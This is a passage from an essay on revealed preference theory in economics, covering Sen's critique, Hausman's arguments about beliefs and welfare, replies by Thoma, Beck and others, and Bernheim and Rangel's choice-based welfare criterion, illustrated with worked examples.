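Public goods are also where governments rely most on willingness to pay. Suppose Nora would pay $50 a year to protect a marsh she will never visit, $20 because she likes to think of the birds and $30 because she believes people have a duty to protect such places. A cost-benefit analyst who enters $50 as the benefit to Nora overstates it by $30. That $30 may deserve weight in the decision, but as her opinion about what is right, as a vote does.

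Commitment can be hard to recognise even in a story made up to illustrate it. *Rational Fools* describes two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first complains that this is unfair. When the second asks which he would have taken, he says the small one. "Then what are you complaining about?" the second replies, since the small one is what the first boy got. Sen took the first boy's anger as a sign that he would have left the large apple out of commitment. Had he acted from sympathy, the other boy's pleasure in the large apple would have made up for the loss. Peacock reports that Geoffrey Brennan doubted whether the story shows commitment, and sets out a reading in which the first boy is following a norm. On such a reading, he may be angry mainly because the other boy broke it.

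Sen later separated three assumptions behind the word "selfish". Osmani lists them: a person's welfare depends only on what she herself has, her only goal is her own welfare, and only her own goals guide her choices. Sympathy violates the first, and a campaigner who gives up her evenings for a cause violates the second. Sen was most critical of the third, which Nora violates if she cleans the kitchen because a rule requires it rather than to achieve a goal of her own. It is debatable whether anyone can do that, since following the rule might then count as her goal. But a person's choices may not reveal her welfare even if she violates only the second assumption, and hardly anybody denies that some people do violate it.

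### Ranking the rankings

Sen's remedy was to give each person several rankings, and then to rank the rankings. Suppose Nora has $100 to spend on a coat for herself, a present for Omar or famine relief.

| Nora's ranking by | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| her own interests, leaving out sympathy | coat | present | relief |
| her welfare, including sympathy | present | coat | relief |
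| what she would choose | present | relief | coat |
| what she thinks most moral | relief | present | coat |

A meta-ranking puts these four rankings in order. By Nora's own morality, the most moral ranking comes first, the one she acts on second, her welfare ranking third and the ranking of her bare interests last. In this example, the number of pairs of options in the wrong order by moral standards rises in the same sequence, from none in the first ranking to three in the last. A meta-ranking can also be about something other than morality, as when a smoker who wishes he didn't like smoking would prefer to have a different ranking from his own.

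An observer of Nora's spending can learn at most the ranking she acts on. When all three options are available, she buys the present, which is also best for her welfare. If the shop has sold out of presents, she gives to famine relief, and the observer will conclude that this does her more good than the coat. Silva-Leander, who put the idea into axioms, lets a person act from self-interest, from moral reasons or from both. If Nora chooses *x* over *y*, the observer can then infer that at least one of these motives favoured *x*, but not which. Without further information, he treats the possibilities as equally likely.

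Sen concluded that economists need introspection and conversation as well as choices. He suggested asking people which of several rankings comes closer to the ranking of their own welfare, as the police ask a witness which of two faces looks more like the suspect. In principle, economists could learn from the answers how much better one option is for a person than another, which Hicks and Allen had shown they cannot learn from ordinary choices. But he described meta-rankings as a structure, not a theory. We can use them to say that Nora acts more morally than her interests require, but not to predict when she will.

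### One apple or two

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. He called the idea that a reasonable person's choices should at least be consistent with each other "essentially confused". His argument therefore also applies to defenders of revealed preference who concede that choices may not measure welfare but keep the axioms as a test of consistency.

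His best-known example takes place at a dinner table. The fruit basket reaches Nora with one apple left in it. She would like the apple, but it would be greedy to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Write *n* for taking nothing, *a* and *b* for the apples, and *C*(*S*) for what she picks from menu *S*:

*C*({*n*, *a*}) = {*n*}

*C*({*n*, *a*, *b*}) = {*a*}

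Nora's choices violate contraction consistency. She picks *a* from the longer menu, so she should still pick it when *b*, which she didn't want, is removed. Instead, she picks *n*. Her choices also violate the weak axiom, since she picks *n* over *a* from the shorter menu and *a* over *n* from the longer one. No single ranking fits both choices. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, points out that contraction consistency is the weakest of the classic conditions on choice and seems almost irresistible as a principle.

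Yet Nora has done nothing odd. In Sen's view she is still maximizing, because she has a clear ranking for each basket. The ranking changes with what is in the basket, which is called menu dependence. Consistency doesn't guarantee good sense either. *Neuroeconomics, Rationality and Preference Formation* (Martins 2007) cites Sen's remark that a person who always chose what he hated most would be perfectly consistent.

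Manners are only one source of menu dependence. In another of Sen's examples, which Baccelli discusses, a reader in an authoritarian state can buy the official newspaper, a dissident one or neither, and buys the official one. When the government bans the dissident paper, he stops reading newspapers because he doesn't want anybody to choose for him. Baccelli traces a similar case, a man who fasts only when there is plenty to eat, to a preference between menus. Gul and Pesendorfer's methods could handle such a preference, since they also model choices between menus, though their diner wants fewer options and this man wants more.

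### When the menu is news

In a second kind of case, the chooser learns something from the menu. A man Nora hardly knows invites her to his house for tea, and she would rather go than stay at home. Then he adds that she could also have some cocaine, and she decides to stay at home. She picks "home" from the longer menu but not from the shorter one, so she has violated contraction consistency again.

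Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain her behaviour by separating what she chooses, which is tea or home, from what she cares about, which is whether she will be having tea with a drug user. Suppose tea in good company is worth 10 to her, an evening at home 6 and tea with a drug user 0. At first she thinks there is a nine in ten chance that the man is harmless, so accepting is worth 9. After he mentions the cocaine, accepting is worth 0. Only her beliefs have changed, not her preferences.

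Baccelli doubts that this case counts against contraction consistency. If the man had offered the cocaine first and then said he had run out, Nora would have stayed at home both times, and her choices would have been consistent. The violation therefore depends on the order of the offers, which a choice function does not record.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish the two kinds of case by whether one can state the person's goal or rule without mentioning the menu. At the tea, Nora wants decent company, and the menu only gives her information about that. At the dinner table, one cannot state her rule without mentioning what else is in the basket, which makes the apple the harder case for the theory.

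### The last apple as a different good

Defenders reply that Sen has described the options badly, because the last apple in a basket and an apple that leaves another behind are different goods, even if they taste the same. Nora ranks an apple that leaves another behind above nothing, and nothing above the last apple. Both her choices follow from this one ranking. Economists routinely make such adjustments. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues note, a person may choose cold salad in hot weather and hot soup in cold weather, and including the weather in the description removes any conflict between the two choices.

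The British game theorist Ken Binmore and the philosopher and economist Don Ross defend a modern version of Samuelson's approach, and philosophers call them and their allies neo-Samuelsonians. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen’s criticism of revealed preference theory and its ‘neo-samuelsonian critique’*, reports their case that Sen's arguments do not harm their theory. The theory describes the pattern in people's choices. They don't deny that people have motives or other hidden mental processes, and Nora's good manners can be one of the causes of that pattern. Binmore likewise treats the numbers in a game as a record of what the players would choose. If Nora cleans the kitchen even though she knows that Omar will clean it too, then 4 and 3 were the wrong numbers, and she was never in a prisoner's dilemma.

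This reply works well as an account of behaviour, and Sen came to a similar view of how to describe options. Osmani explains that Sen distinguished a bare outcome, such as having an apple, from a "comprehensive" outcome, which includes how the person came to have it. But the 4 and the 3 stood for how well off Nora would be, and if Binmore replaces them with numbers that match her choice, the new numbers no longer measure that. Nora still gives something up to clean the kitchen, and the revised game does not record it.

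Bossert and Suzumura propose a different repair, which makes the problem plainer. They keep the apples as they are and list the choices that a norm forbids, each as a pair of a menu and an option. Nora's list has one entry, taking *a* from {*n*, *a*}. They then require only that whatever she picks is at least as good as everything else the norm allows. She may only take nothing when the basket holds one apple, but when it holds two she may take what she likes, and she takes an apple. Both choices fit a ranking that puts apples above nothing.

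Both repairs fit everything Nora did. But if satisfying her preferences makes her better off, the two rankings give opposite answers about whether she would be better off eating the last apple. According to the redescribed ranking she would not, because she prefers having nothing to taking the last apple. According to the other ranking she would, because she likes apples more than nothing and only manners hold her back. To decide between them, we need to know whether taking the last apple would spoil it for her or whether she is giving up a treat for the sake of others. Sen said that choices could not show this difference between welfare and commitment.

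### Which differences count?

Redescription also needs a limit. If an economist may put any feature of the menu into the description of an option, then "an apple from a basket of one", "an apple from a basket of two" and "an apple from a basket of three" are all different goods. No option appears on two menus, so no two choices can conflict, whatever Nora does. The list of norms has the same weakness. If the norm on every menu forbids everything except what she picked, then she always picks the best of the options allowed, even if she chose by rolling dice. Bossert and Suzumura put almost no restriction on where the norms come from, although they don't recommend adopting just any norm.

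Describing the options in too little detail also causes trouble. An economist who ignores the second apple and writes down only "apple" and "nothing" will think that Nora faced the same menu twice and picked differently, and may conclude that she is indifferent. Her choices look contradictory if the economist counts the second apple as another option, and sensible if the economist treats the last apple as special.

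Bhattacharyya and colleagues build the decision into their model. They pair each option *x* with the menu it came from, and the analyst has to state when

(*x*, *A*) ~ (*x*, *B*)

meaning that choosing *x* from menu *A* is the same thing, for this person's purposes, as choosing *x* from menu *B*. If the analyst says "always", the model is the old theory and Nora is inconsistent. If the analyst says "never", no choice can count against the model. Everything useful lies in between, and to find the right place one has to know what the person cares about. They conclude that their model can absorb Sen's examples without weakening his argument at all. Baccelli reaches much the same verdict from the other side. He thinks that the examples, properly described, may not refute contraction consistency, but one can describe them properly only by considering the person's preferences, which supports Sen's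 main claim.

A neo-Samuelsonian could answer that more choices would show which rule Nora follows, without anyone having to ask her. Her rule might be never to empty the basket, or never to take the only fruit of its kind. If she is offered a basket with one apple and three pears, the first rule allows her to take the apple and the second does not. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, describes a view on which predictive success is all the justification the theory needs. On this view, economists may keep its assumptions as working hypotheses while it predicts well, and should look for a better theory if it doesn't.

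This is a good answer for prediction. But whoever designed the test with the pears had already guessed two rules because she knows what table manners are. She didn't check whether Nora avoids apples in wicker baskets, or in baskets that hold an odd number of fruit, although the original choices would fit either rule if the baskets had those features. We can use Nora's choices to eliminate possible rules, but somebody who understands people has to propose them, and for welfare she also has to say which of the remaining rules Nora follows for her own sake.

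Hédoin thinks the modern theory partly escapes Sen's criticism, but that the criticism still holds outside consumer choice and markets, especially where preferences are incomplete or where people act at more than one level. Suppose Nora has two job offers, one near her ailing father and one in the city where she has always wanted to live. She may be unable to rank them. This is different from finding them equally good, because then an extra $500 a year from either employer would decide it. She has to take one, and an observer will record a preference she never formed. Sen called such a choice maximal because she ranks no option above the one she took, though she hasn't judged it at least as good as the other. In the shared kitchen, Nora can act at two levels. She may ask what she should do, or what she and Omar should do together, and she can reach different answers.

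### Learning to want little

In all these cases Nora has wants of her own, and someone who knew enough about her motives could work them out. Sen's writing on poverty raises a doubt that this knowledge would not remove. People who have had very little for a long time may stop wanting what they cannot hope to get. Philosophers call their remaining wants adaptive preferences.

A farm labourer might pay $2 to see a doctor about her back, while her landlord would pay $40 to see one about his. Much of the gap arises because he has more money. An analyst could remove that part by offering her either a free appointment or $40 in cash. If she takes the cash because her children need shoes, she may well be choosing wisely. But she may take it because everyone she knows has a bad back by the age of thirty and she has never thought of it as something a doctor could treat. An analyst who relies on her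 choice will then undervalue the clinic, even though the choice reveals her preference correctly. The Pareto criterion doesn't help her either. If she can gain only at the landlord's expense, her misery and his luxury are together Pareto optimal. Sen wrote in 1987 that such an optimum may come "hot from Hell".

*Amartya Sen as paternalist*, an article from the IEA, a free-market think tank in London, objects that this reasoning leads to paternalism. It compares Sen with advocates of "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented that steer people towards better ones. These advocates attribute people's taste for fatty food or their low savings to cognitive biases that hide their real preferences. Sen, in the article's account, attributes the gap between what people believe and what is in their interests to adaptation. Both expect public policy to correct the error, in Sen's case through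 public education.

The objection is weaker because economists can doubt a preference without overruling it. An economist can believe that the labourer's choice understates how much the clinic would help her without believing that anyone may force her to go. The article itself attributes to Sen the remedy of education, which mostly adds to what people can choose.

But the critics are right that somebody has to decide whose preferences have adapted. Everyone's tastes depend partly on what was available. A man who takes up chess after losing the use of his legs has adapted, but few people would dismiss his love of chess as a symptom. If officials may dismiss any preference they dislike as adaptive, they will do so most often to poor people. One check is to see what people want once they have had the alternative. If labourers who have been treated would not accept $40 to live with the pain again,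 their earlier choices probably undervalued the clinic. Education is harder to judge this way, because a year of school may change what a woman values as well as what she knows, and an official who won't accept that she has refused for good reasons can always say she needs another year.

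## Hausman: choices depend on beliefs, and getting what one prefers is not welfare

The farm labourer who takes $40 instead of a free appointment may never have heard that a doctor can treat a bad back. If so, her choice reflects what she believes about doctors as well as what she wants. Daniel Hausman argues that all choices depend on beliefs in this way, so nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believed. He also objects that people sometimes prefer what is worse for them, a problem that would remain even if economists knew people's preferences perfectly.

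### Romeo's mistake

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, Hausman uses *Romeo and Juliet* to show that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so choices alone don't reveal what people prefer. Juliet takes a drug that makes her look dead, and Romeo finds her in the tomb and poisons himself shortly before she wakes. If people prefer what they choose to whatever else they could have had, Romeo preferred death to life with Juliet. In fact, he would have liked best to live with her, but he believed she was dead, and he preferred death to living without her.

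Beck retells a less tragic case, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado cream. An economist who records that Sam prefers eating wasabi to leaving it will probably be wrong about what she does next time, because she now knows what is in the bowl, even though her tastes haven't changed.

A little algebra shows how far the problem goes. Suppose Omar may take one of two free tickets. Ticket A pays $100 if it rains tomorrow, and ticket B pays $100 if it doesn't. Let *q* be the probability he gives to rain, and *u*(100) and *u*(0) his utilities from winning and from getting nothing. If he picks the ticket with the higher expected utility, the average of the two utilities weighted by their probabilities, he takes A when

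(2*q* − 1)(*u*(100) − *u*(0)) > 0

The product is positive if Omar wants the money and thinks rain more likely than not, or if he would rather not have the money and thinks rain unlikely. His choice shows the sign of the product but not of either factor. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concludes that revealed preference is an unclear notion that economists should abandon. Berneman, in *A Critique of Hausman’s Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, states the extreme form of the point, that any choices are consistent with any preferences given the right beliefs.

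An economist could collect more choices. If Omar takes $100 rather than nothing, he presumably likes money, and his choice of ticket A then shows that he expects rain. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage proved that, if somebody's choices among bets satisfy certain axioms, one can work out both their probabilities and their utilities. But this method assumes that Omar understands each offer as the economist describes it. If he leaves the $100 on the table because he thinks the notes are forged, he hasn't shown that he dislikes money. However many bets the economist offers, she has to know at least some of his beliefs in another way. Formal proofs have since shown that the same difficulty applies to machines that infer goals from behaviour.

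Hausman allows that once we know a person's beliefs, her choices reveal her preferences. Berneman thinks even this is too generous. An investor may want the highest return and believe that soybeans will earn more than a mutual fund, but buy the fund because she panics or makes a mistake with the order. Borrowing a term from the philosopher Donald Davidson, Berneman says her preference and belief were not "efficacious", meaning they did not cause her choice. Similarly, the tourist in London knew which side the British drive on but looked the wrong way. The correction seems right, but it does not help revealed preference theory, because it adds one more thing that an economist has to know about the investor and cannot learn from her purchase.

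### Everything that counts, in one ranking

In Hausman's view, a preference is a "total subjective comparative evaluation". It is comparative because it ranks options against each other, whereas a person can want a holiday without comparing it to anything. It is subjective because it ranks the options as the person understands them. It is total because it includes everything that influences her choice except her beliefs and constraints, such as her budget. If Nora leaves the last apple in the basket out of politeness, then according to Hausman she prefers to leave it, because her ranking already takes politeness into account. Most people would say instead that she would prefer to eat it but is being polite.

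Sen wanted several rankings for each person. Hausman thinks that economists use only one concept of preference and are right to do so, because it keeps their explanations simple. If Nora's choices change, her preferences, beliefs or constraints must have changed. But a single ranking mixes her interests with her duties and whims, so Hausman accepts that economists cannot assume that it measures her welfare.

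Nobody has a ranking as complete and stable as the theory requires. In Hausman's example, a man is deciding between one scoop of ice cream and two, and his answer may depend on how much he had for dinner, whether he is on a diet and whether the ice cream is likely to drip on his suit. A ranking that held in all circumstances would have to rank complete states of the world. Hausman regards such a ranking as an idealization that can work well enough for somebody comparing a few cars.

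Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, argues that economists neither hold Hausman's view of preference nor need an explicit definition. On Angner's reading, Hausman's account commits economists to the claim that people weigh countless considerations before they prefer anything. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, admits that some of his wording suggested this, but denies that he meant it. He says a total ranking can be hasty or rest on a whim, as long as nothing else influences the choice. This answers Angner's charge, but it also makes the account less distinctive. If people can have a preference without evaluating the options, then a preference is whatever ranks the options and combines with beliefs to produce a choice, and Angner can say that this was already part of the theory.

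### Outcomes that nobody offers her

Hausman's argument from game theory is harder for a behaviourist to answer. Suppose Nora has $10, which she can keep or pass to Omar. If she passes it, it grows to $30, and Omar decides whether to share it.

| What happens | Nora gets | Omar gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nora keeps the money | $10 | $0 |
| Nora passes it and Omar shares | $15 | $15 |
| Nora passes it and Omar keeps it all | $0 | $30 |

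If Nora cares only about her average winnings, she should pass the money when she thinks Omar is more than two-thirds likely to share. To work out that threshold, she has to compare all three outcomes. But she never chooses between the second and the third, because Omar makes that choice. If her preferences were only patterns in her choices, she would have no preference between those two outcomes, and a game theorist could not write down her payoffs. If she keeps the $10, Omar never makes a choice, but she may have kept it because of what she expected him to do.

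Elections have the same structure. A voter cannot choose who wins, but her preference about who wins explains which box she marks.

Binmore answers that we can find the payoffs by observing simpler decisions. In the shared kitchen, we would ask what Nora would do if she knew Omar had cleaned, and if she knew he hadn't. If she leaves the mess in both cases, we assign leaving it a payoff of 4 and cleaning 3 in the first case, and 2 and 1 in the second. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, agrees with Binmore that rational players in a true prisoner's dilemma don't cooperate, but denies that their choices define the payoffs. When Nora plays, she doesn't know what Omar will do, so she faces a different decision from one in which he has already acted.

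Binmore's two questions also can't reveal everything in the table. The game is a dilemma because Nora would rather they both cleaned (3) than neither did (2), but she cannot choose between those outcomes, since she doesn't control Omar. An economist could draw up a contract that binds them both and see whether she signs, but her signature would be evidence of a preference she already had before she saw the contract. Lehtinen and Hausman therefore have the stronger argument. Binmore describes a sensible way to find out people's payoffs, but his method doesn't define what those payoffs are.

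### Thoma: let beliefs describe the options

A behaviourist can accept that choices depend on beliefs. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues that economists need to know people's beliefs only to describe the options, and can still treat a preference as a pattern in what a person does or would choose. On this view, Sam revealed no taste for wasabi, because she thought she was choosing avocado cream. Romeo preferred death to life without Juliet, because those were the options he thought he had.

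Beck sets out Thoma's two conditions on a good description. It must be consistent with the person's beliefs about her options and their consequences, and it must include any feature that would change her choice if she came to believe it was present or absent. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, writing about a similar case in which somebody takes a real apple for a wax one, is not sure what consistency with a person's beliefs means. Consistency alone is not enough, because "green paste" is consistent with everything Sam believes, but if we say that she prefers eating green paste, we will expect her to eat wasabi. The second condition rules out that description. Sam would put the spoon down if she believed it held wasabi, so the description has to mention avocado.

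Beck asks why such features should matter. The obvious explanation is that Sam cares about them. In that case, Beck argues, Thoma is using information about Sam's motives without calling it that.

This objection seems to go too far. One can discover that a switch controls a lamp without knowing anything about the wiring, and Thoma can likewise discover which features change Sam's choices without saying why they do. Beck makes a stronger point, taken from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Many economists became behaviourists so that they could rely on choices alone. But to apply Thoma's method, an economist must first find out what Sam believed about the paste, and Sam's choices won't show that unless the economist already knows what she likes. Thoma has shown that one can be a behaviourist about preference without contradiction. However, the thesis that only choices count as evidence fails,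 and Gul and Pesendorfer needed it to keep psychology out of economics.

Hausman adds that an observer can no longer see Thoma's options. Suppose Nora and Omar both walk into Pizza Bella Napoli. Nora likes it best, while Omar prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. In Thoma's description they have chosen different things, although anyone watching would say they did the same thing.

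He also objects to the appeal to hypothetical choices. To say that Nora would take toast over bran flakes is to predict what she would do if she believed she could have either. If the prediction is true, she must have some disposition now that makes it true, and Hausman says this disposition is a preference in the mentalist's sense. Thoma could reply that glass is disposed to break and has no mind. But Nora's disposition differs from the glass's because it works only through her beliefs.

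### Can a choice explain a choice?

If "Nora prefers falafel" means only that she chooses falafel, then saying she chose it because she preferred it just means she chose it because she chose it. Critics add that economists use preferences to explain what causes choices, which this definition rules out because an event cannot cause itself.

Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that both complaints assume a view of explanation that behaviourists should reject. Unificationism, a rival view, holds that we explain a fact by showing that it fits a pattern that covers many other facts. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, because if one ranking fits Nora's last forty lunches, pointing this out tells us more than that she ordered falafel today.

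Some defenders of behaviourism argue that one choice can count as a cause of another, because changing the first would change the second. Beck tests this idea with a principle of expected utility theory, that someone who picks coffee over tea should also pick a coin toss that might win her coffee over one that might win her tea. Suppose somebody jogs Nora's arm as she reaches for the coffee, and she ends up with the tea. We have no reason to expect her to pick the coin toss for tea as well. But if her doctor tells her to give up caffeine, she is likely to change both choices. So the two choices have a common cause, and "preference" is a natural name for it.

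Behaviourists can instead say that circumstances cause choices, and that "preference" is shorthand for how a person responds to circumstances. Beck answers with an example from Guala. Tony and Vince both give nothing towards a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will give and is sorry the fair won't happen. Vince hates Christmas fairs. Someone who knows about Tony's regret can predict that he, unlike Vince, will give if the neighbours start to. A behaviourist can record this difference after the neighbours have given, but has trouble explaining why Tony's regret was evidence of it beforehand.

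Vredenburgh therefore has the better argument about circularity, and Beck has the better argument about causes. The causes matter more to an economist who wants to predict what people will do after a new tax or a health warning, when the old pattern may no longer hold.

### Minds without brain scans

Some economists suspect that if their theories refer to mental states, they will end up having to use brain scans too. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism but reject the use of brain scans. They hold that preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons, which physicists also cannot observe directly. But a mind is described at a higher level than a brain, so people with different brains may share a preference, much as differently built computers can run the same program. Gul and Pesendorfer were right that very different brains could produce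 the same choices. This is a reason to keep economics separate from neuroscience, but not a reason to keep it separate from psychology.

Dietrich and List also accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of confusing the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots and pans as evidence of how people lived. Psychologists and linguists used to be behaviourists too, but most abandoned behaviourism after Noam Chomsky attacked B. F. Skinner's account of language in 1959. Chomsky argued that children could not learn to speak by responding to stimuli alone. Children's grammatical mistakes, for example, are not what random trial and error would produce.

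Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that a discipline may choose its own subject, just as an archaeologist may study only pots. But an archaeologist who does so should not make claims about the people who cooked in them, and economists do make claims about what people want. The comparison with electrons is too strong, though. Physicists get the same answer when they measure an electron's charge in several ways, but only experiments can show whether different ways of measuring a preference agree.

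In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma doubts that people have the mental states that mentalists need. Thoma describes a woman who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both days into one ranking, an economist has to treat coffee before a meeting and coffee on a quiet day as different options. But on the quiet day she just thinks she would like a coffee. She doesn't think about meetings, so the theory's detailed ranking does not seem to be in her mind.

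Beck replies that a preference can be a mental state without being a conscious judgement. In a functional account, a preference is whatever responds to the features of the options and, together with beliefs, produces a choice. The woman's preference is then the whole mechanism that leads her to coffee on quiet days and to tea before meetings, even if she is aware of only part of it. Thoma had listed three benefits of treating the mind as a black box: economics keeps a clear boundary with psychology, does not depend on disputed theories of how people decide, and applies to people who decide in different ways. Beck points out that the functional account has the same benefits, because it too leaves open how the mechanism works.

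Thoma anticipated this reply and asked what the mechanism adds. "She chose coffee because of whatever makes her choose coffee" explains little. Beck largely concedes this for a single cup, but not for a long series of choices. Suppose an economist has watched the woman only on quiet days. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea accurately summarizes the choices he has seen, but it is false as a claim about the mechanism, as her choice at the next meeting will show.

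Thoma can avoid this by including what the woman would choose before a meeting. But something about her today must make it true that she would choose tea then, and Beck can say that this is her preference. Beck's argument is stronger, although the two positions are close by now. Hausman has also moved in this direction. He grants Guala that committees, animals and robots can have preferences of a sort, as dispositions that depend on beliefs, which means his own account covers only human preferences. Functionalists and behaviourists still differ mainly over evidence. If a preference is a mechanism, it makes sense to ask the woman why she ordered tea.

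### When people prefer what is worse for them

Hausman's objection about welfare applies even when an economist knows exactly what somebody prefers. He gives the example of Abigail, who wants the Republicans to win back the Senate although she correctly believes that the result will not affect her own interests. If they win, her preference is satisfied, in the sense that the world is as she wanted it to be, but she is no better off.

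In their 2009 article, Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson therefore deny that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. They argue that preferences can still be evidence of welfare, provided that people are self-interested, well informed and good judges of what is good for them. If Nora ranks *x* above *y* and is thinking only of her own good, she believes that *x* is better for her. If she also knows the facts and judges them well, she is probably right. An economist can use this reasoning without defining welfare.

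Nora isn't acting out of self-interest when she gives a kidney to a stranger and loses $3,000 in wages while she recovers. Her doctors have explained the risks and she has thought them over carefully. An analyst who goes by what she was willing to give up will record the operation as worth at least $3,000 to her. But she did it for the stranger's sake and expected to be worse off. If she also expected to feel proud for years, part of the $3,000 may reflect a benefit to her, but her decision doesn't show how much.

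Omar pays $200 a month more for a ground-floor flat than he would for the same flat upstairs, because he hates stairs. He doesn't know that radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer, is seeping in through the floor. He is thinking of his own good and weighs what he knows sensibly, so his only problem is missing information. A defender of preference satisfaction could borrow Thoma's idea and say that Omar never preferred this flat, because he wanted a safe one on the ground floor and failed to get it. But then his $200 measures the value of a flat he doesn't live in. Either way, the analyst can't count the $200 as a benefit of the flat he has.

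Nora can also judge badly when she has all the facts and is thinking only of herself. A lender offers her $300 for a weekend away if she repays $450 in a month. She has read the terms and knows that the repayment will leave her short of rent. She would advise a friend in the same position to refuse, but she signs because the weekend is easier to imagine than next month's rent. The advice she would have given her friend is evidence that she judged badly. Her signature alone is not, since for some people the weekend would be worth it.

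Some philosophers try to rescue the theory by identifying welfare with what people would prefer if they were fully informed. This solves the problem of Omar's flat but not that of Nora's kidney, because she would still have given it however much she knew. It also means judging welfare by choices nobody has observed instead of the ones people have made.

Hausman and McPherson's view is compatible with much of ordinary economics. When Nora buys shoes, she is usually buying them for herself and knows what suits her, so the price she will pay is decent evidence of how much they benefit her. When she says in a survey what she would pay to protect a distant marsh, an analyst has more reason to be careful about treating her answer as evidence of her welfare. An analyst who defines welfare by choice has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

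But to apply the conditions, an analyst has to know something about what is good for Nora apart from what she prefers. This is easy with radon, because nobody needs a theory of welfare to recognise that it is harmful. It is harder with the loan, where officials could misuse the label "bad judge" as easily as the label "adaptive". Robert Sugden, a British economist who has debated these questions with Hausman, would rather economists stopped assessing people's welfare altogether.

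### What agreement leaves out

Hausman assessed Gul and Pesendorfer's position in *Mindless or mindful economics* (2008), which appeared in the same book as their essay, and returned to the subject in his 2010 essay on hedonism. He shares their doubts about happiness as a measure of welfare. But he argues that when they define welfare by what people would choose or agree to, they either abandon the ordinary concept of welfare or bring it back in without acknowledging it.

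Suppose everyone in Omar's building votes to block the air vents to save on heating, not knowing that the draughts have been clearing out radon. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, this is a Pareto improvement because everyone chooses it. The city council then asks an economist whether the residents will be better off. If she says yes and means only that they all agreed, the council has learned how they voted, which it could have found out without her, but still doesn't know whether the change is good for them. If she means that their lives will go better, she is using the ordinary concept of welfare, and her answer is wrong because the radon will no longer be cleared out.

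Gul and Pesendorfer's best answer is to concede that they have abandoned the ordinary concept of welfare, because they can assess institutions such as the office canteen without it. Agreement also matters apart from well-being, because a change that everyone wants doesn't have to be forced on anyone.

This is a good defence, but of a subject narrower than welfare economics. Few policies have everyone's agreement, and a cost-benefit analyst who weighs Nora's gain against Omar's loss must mean something other than agreement by "gain" and "loss". Even a unanimous vote depends on what the voters believe. If somebody gave the residents a radon detector, they would probably vote to reopen the vents. The economist would then have to decide which vote to report as their welfare, and the only reason to prefer the second is that the residents now know about the radon.

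## Keeping choice as the standard while allowing for mistakes

Many behavioural economists, who study how real decisions depart from the standard model, think they can still judge welfare by choice in cases like the vote to block the air vents. Some would exclude choices based on a mistake and use only the remaining ones. Others would keep the mistaken choices and work out what the person was trying to achieve. Either way, an economist has to distinguish a mistake from an unusual preference.

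### Never chosen when the other is available

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, record the situation in which a person chooses as well as her menu. They pair each menu *X* with a frame *d*, a feature of the situation that may change what she picks but that isn't part of what she gets. The order of the options on a list is a frame, and so is the time at which she chooses. *C*(*X*, *d*) stands for the options she is willing to pick from menu *X* in frame *d*. Bernheim and Rangel then call *x* unambiguously better than *y*, written *x* ≻ *y* here, if

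*y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*) for any menu *X* and frame *d* in which both *x* and *y* are available

In other words, she never chooses *y* when she could have *x*.

Suppose Nora is going to a conference dinner tomorrow. Her ranking of the meals depends on when she has to choose.

| When Nora chooses | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the day before | salad | burger | nothing |
| at the table, hungry | burger | salad | nothing |

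She never skips dinner when either meal is available, so the salad and the burger are both unambiguously better than nothing. But she chooses the salad over the burger one day and the burger the next, so the two meals stay unranked. If the organiser has to order for her, he knows he should order one of the two meals, but not which one.

The frame in this example is the time of choice, not hunger. Nora will be equally hungry when she eats, whenever she chooses, and Bernheim and Rangel count that hunger as part of what happens to her. To decide whether something is a frame or a feature of an option, they suggest asking whether it would stay the same if somebody else made the decision. A car's colour would stay the same, but the organiser cannot give Nora "a salad that Nora chose the day before" by choosing for her. If economists described the meals in that way, her choices would no longer conflict,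 but the organiser could no longer use them to choose for her.

When Nora has a consistent ranking in each frame, and could face any menu in any frame, the criterion takes a familiar form. Let *u*ᵈ be a utility function for her choices in frame *d*. Then

*x* ≻ *y* exactly when *u*ᵈ(*x*) > *u*ᵈ(*y*) for every frame *d*

This is like a Pareto improvement that yesterday's Nora and tonight's Nora must both approve, although Bernheim and Rangel don't have to claim that she is two people.

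The criterion also works when a person's choices don't fit a ranking even within one frame. In the earlier example, Nora picks cake over fruit salad, fruit salad over sorbet, and sorbet over cake when offered two desserts at a time. If she picks cake when all three are available, cake is unambiguously better than fruit salad, and fruit salad than sorbet, but cake and sorbet are unranked because she has chosen each when the other was available. The relation isn't transitive, but it can never form a cycle. A cycle would make each of the three desserts unambiguously worse than another, so she could not choose any of them from the full menu, and she has to choose one.

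Bernheim and Rangel prove that no criterion can rank more pairs than theirs without overruling one of the person's choices. For example, a criterion that ranked the salad above the burger would imply that Nora chose badly at the table.

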